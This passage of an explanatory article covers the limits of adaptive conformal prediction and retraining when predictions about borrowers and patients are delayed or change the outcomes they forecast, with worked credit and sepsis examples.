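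If misses keep coming, α*ₜ* eventually falls below zero, and the range becomes infinite and cannot miss. In the same way, a long run of hits ends with an empty range, which must miss. So α*ₜ* never strays far outside the interval from 0 to 1, and adding up the updates over *T* months gives

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η) / (*T*η)

This bound holds for any data. Starting from 10%, the right side is 181/*T*. After 60 months it is about 3, or 300 percentage points, which is no limit because the share of misses cannot be off by more than 90 points. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 point takes 18,100 outcomes, or about 1,500 years of monthly data on one borrower. A larger step would shorten this, but with a step of 0.1, a single miss would cut α*ₜ* from 10% to 1%, and a second would make the next range infinite.

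One of the paper's tests involved forecasting the volatility of stock prices. The main results cover four of the twelve stocks tested, which were chosen because a method without the adjustment clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all twelve. However, a stock provides thousands of daily outcomes, far more than a borrower does.

Even perfect coverage on average over time does not guarantee coverage for one person in a particular month. The ranges could contain her balance throughout nine good years and miss it every month of the tenth, when she most needs the lender to understand her finances. If the lender runs the method on all its customers together, the ranges could also be right every time for 90% of them and never for the rest. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) accordingly describes coverage on average over the stream as a weaker guarantee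 than the usual one.

Gibbs and Candès also have a result about coverage at single time steps. But according to *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), it needs three assumptions that nobody can reasonably expect to hold in practice, including that the size of the shift is known. El Halabi and Brandt (2026) extend this result in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, but assume that the hidden environment behind the data is stationary, so a guarantee for a particular month again depends on stationarity.

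Borrowing information from other people doesn't avoid the problem either. Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, base each prediction range on the latest errors for similar cases, which helps most when outcomes for the case itself are scarce. They also prove that a forecaster cannot tell from the data whether the similar cases are similar enough. In their proof, everything the forecaster sees beforehand has the same distribution in two situations, but the range never misses in one and misses half the time in the other. Their guarantee assumes that every case has a stable profile, and they tested the method on finance, retail and electricity data rather than on people.

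### Outcomes that take years to observe

All these methods learn from outcomes, but a lender that predicts in 2026 who will default within five years has to wait until 2031 for the full results.

El Halabi and Brandt work out how delayed outcomes affect adaptive conformal inference. With a delay of τ steps, each update can use only a range from τ steps earlier, so the procedure splits into τ separate sequences, updated in rotation. For monthly predictions about the next five years, τ is 60, and each sequence is updated once every five years. The bound on the share of misses becomes 60 times as large, and guaranteeing an error of at most 1 point would take about 90,000 years. That is a worst case, and real errors should usually be much smaller. Scoring a thousand borrowers a month would not improve the bound, because it multiplies both the total number of predictions and the number waiting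 for an outcome.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) handles delay in the same way, by running separate copies of a method in turn. The method's regret bound grows with the 2/3 power of the number of predictions, so splitting the data among 60 copies makes the bound about four times as large.

The harm a delay does depends on how long old information stays useful. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time it takes for the correlation between errors to fall to 37% of its starting value. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well when errors drifted gradually, and less well when they switched between regimes. For the borrower with calm and strained periods, the correlation takes about 9.5 months to fall to 37%. A one-month delay is short by comparison, but after five years the correlation has fallen to 0.2% of its starting value, so feedback that late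 provides almost no information about her present state.

Delay can also make a method overcorrect. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) points out that a forecaster may issue several predictions before it sees the effect of its last adjustment. Someone also has to track each prediction until its outcome arrives, and *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies what to do when only some can be tracked. Some outcomes never arrive. For example, a lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Tu and Giesecke prove that the data cannot be used to determine how good the predictions were in such cases.

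A lender can get earlier feedback by predicting an earlier event, such as a missed payment within six months. But it then has to assume that early missed payments still lead to default as often as they used to, and it can check this only on loans that are at least five years old.

### Retraining on outcomes that the model has changed

Most institutions deal with change by retraining their models on newer data. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes simulations of the pandemic in which retrained models for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did better than those that weren't updated. How often a model needs retraining depends on its features. The Scottish model relied heavily on age, past admissions and prescriptions, and needed no update for three years. But *Prediction without intervention*, which is about missed medical appointments, warns that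 behavioural signals drift quickly.

Retraining is harder to justify if the model changes the outcomes. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They write *D*(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that results when an institution uses a model with parameters θ. The model is performatively stable if retraining it on data from *D*(θ) gives the same parameters θ.

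A prediction about a person can change the outcome it predicts, but only if someone sees it or acts on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes too far in holding that every prediction about people has this effect. But lenders, courts and hospitals do make predictions in order to act on them.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

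Here ε limits how far the distribution can move for each unit of change in the model. γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks towards zero if this number is below 1. If the model is a single predicted risk and the loss is the squared error, γ and β are equal, and the condition is that a one-point change in the prediction moves the actual risk by less than one point.

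For example, suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and each point of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to add half a point to the actual risk. A model trained on low-interest loans predicts 10%, so 15% default. The retrained model predicts 15%, so 17.5% default. Further retraining gives default rates of 18.75%, 19.4% and so on, approaching 20%, where the prediction matches the default rate.

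The final model is perfectly calibrated for the group, yet half of the defaults happen only because of the prediction. Calibration therefore can't show whether a risk already existed or was caused by the prediction. If each point of predicted risk instead added 1.2 points to the actual risk, the predictions would go from 10% to 22%, 36% and 54%, and pass 99% after five rounds.

Retraining can also make predictions alternate instead of settling. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of sepsis without early treatment and a 20% risk with it, and the hospital treats everybody whose predicted risk is at least 30%. The first model predicts 40%, so the hospital treats the patients and 20% develop sepsis. The retrained model predicts 20%, so the hospital stops treating them and 40% develop sepsis. No prediction is stable, because a prediction of 30% or more leads to a rate of 20%, and a lower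 one leads to a rate of 40%. Perdomo and colleagues give a more extreme example in which the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The condition fails because moving the prediction from just below 30% to just above it changes the actual risk by 20 percentage points.

Keeping the old data makes the swings smaller. If the hospital always retrains on all past years, its predictions soon stay between about 27% and 30%. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining settle in a wider class of problems. The 2025 review also reports a study of feedback loops in healthcare in which training on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. In the hospital example, however, the steadier prediction is wrong for both treated and untreated patients.

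### Strong feedback and outside change

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining with a penalty for large predictions can settle even if feedback is strong, as long as part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. In the example where each point of predicted risk adds 1.2 points to the actual risk, a penalty that halves every retrained prediction makes the model settle at 12.5%, but 25% of the borrowers then default. If the feedback is equally strong for everybody, the model still ranks people correctly by the risk they would have had without the feedback, but its probabilities are far too low.

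Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback. In the example where the predictions settled, the first three were 10%, 15% and 17.5%. The second step was half as large as the first, so the strength of the feedback is 0.5. This method works only if nothing else changes in the meantime. If the borrowers' underlying risk had risen by 1 point before the third prediction, that prediction would have been 18.5%, and the lender would have calculated a strength of 0.7.

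Perdomo and colleagues make this assumption explicit by requiring that using the same model at two different times produce the same distribution. People's responses to predictions must therefore be stationary, even if their outcomes are not. Lee and Zrnic allow part of the distribution to change for outside reasons, and find that the total regret from retraining has an upper bound that grows with how far the stable model moves over time. Retraining therefore works well when outside change is slow, but poorly when it is fast and unpredictable.

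Feedback can increase the error caused by this delay. Suppose the borrowers' underlying risk rises by 1 point each round. Without feedback, the estimate from a model trained on the previous round is always 1 point too low. With a feedback strength of 0.5, it is 2 points too low.

### Evidence from credit and hospitals

Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on credit data from 18,357 people, but simulated how those people would respond to the model. Applicants could change three of the ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to get a better score without becoming more likely to repay. Repeated retraining settled on a stable model within a few rounds when these changes were hard to make, but never did when they were easy enough. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) adjusts the threshold for approving loans instead of the model, and kept the lender's losses under control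 in a credit-scoring test even though applicants manipulated their features. This approach may not do as well as retraining the whole model.

A hospital's predictive model can appear less accurate when doctors act on its warnings and prevent the outcomes it predicted. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated the use of a published model by doctors who treated some of the patients it flagged. The more often they treated and the more effective the treatment was, the further the model's measured AUC fell, although the model did not change. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might therefore abandon it when it was preventing the most harm.

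The opposite error is harder to notice. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves a scarce form of life support for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients go without it and die. After retraining, the model predicts 0%. The model is then stable, and its predictions come true every time. If life support improves in later years, the hospital will have no data showing that such patients could now survive.

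Balcarcel and colleagues recommend predicting a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. In the sepsis example, the hospital would then have two stable risk estimates, 40% without treatment and 20% with it, and no reason to switch between them. Estimating both requires a randomised trial or strong assumptions about why some patients got the treatment and others didn't. Trials can take years, and by then patients and treatments may have changed.

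A cheaper method compares patients just above the threshold for an alert with those just below it, who are almost equally ill. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts this method to models that a hospital keeps updating, so that past patients' outcomes influence how later patients are treated. Its simulations gave stable results with 3,000 patients. But hospitals may score a patient many times during a stay, and an analyst might use the highest score for the comparison. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) warns that the care prompted by one alert can change later scores, including the highest.

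The Scottish emergency-admission score shows how hard it is to separate predictions from the responses to them in an existing system. Family doctors could already see an earlier version of the score when the new model's training period began, so the training data include the effects of any care that version prompted. If doctors prevented admissions among the highest-scoring patients, the new model underestimates the risk such patients would face without that care. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026), which also uses real data on job-training assignments, proves a general trade-off between changing outcomes and learning from them. The more successfully doctors act on the score, the less we can learn from the resulting records about what would happen to patients if nobody acted.
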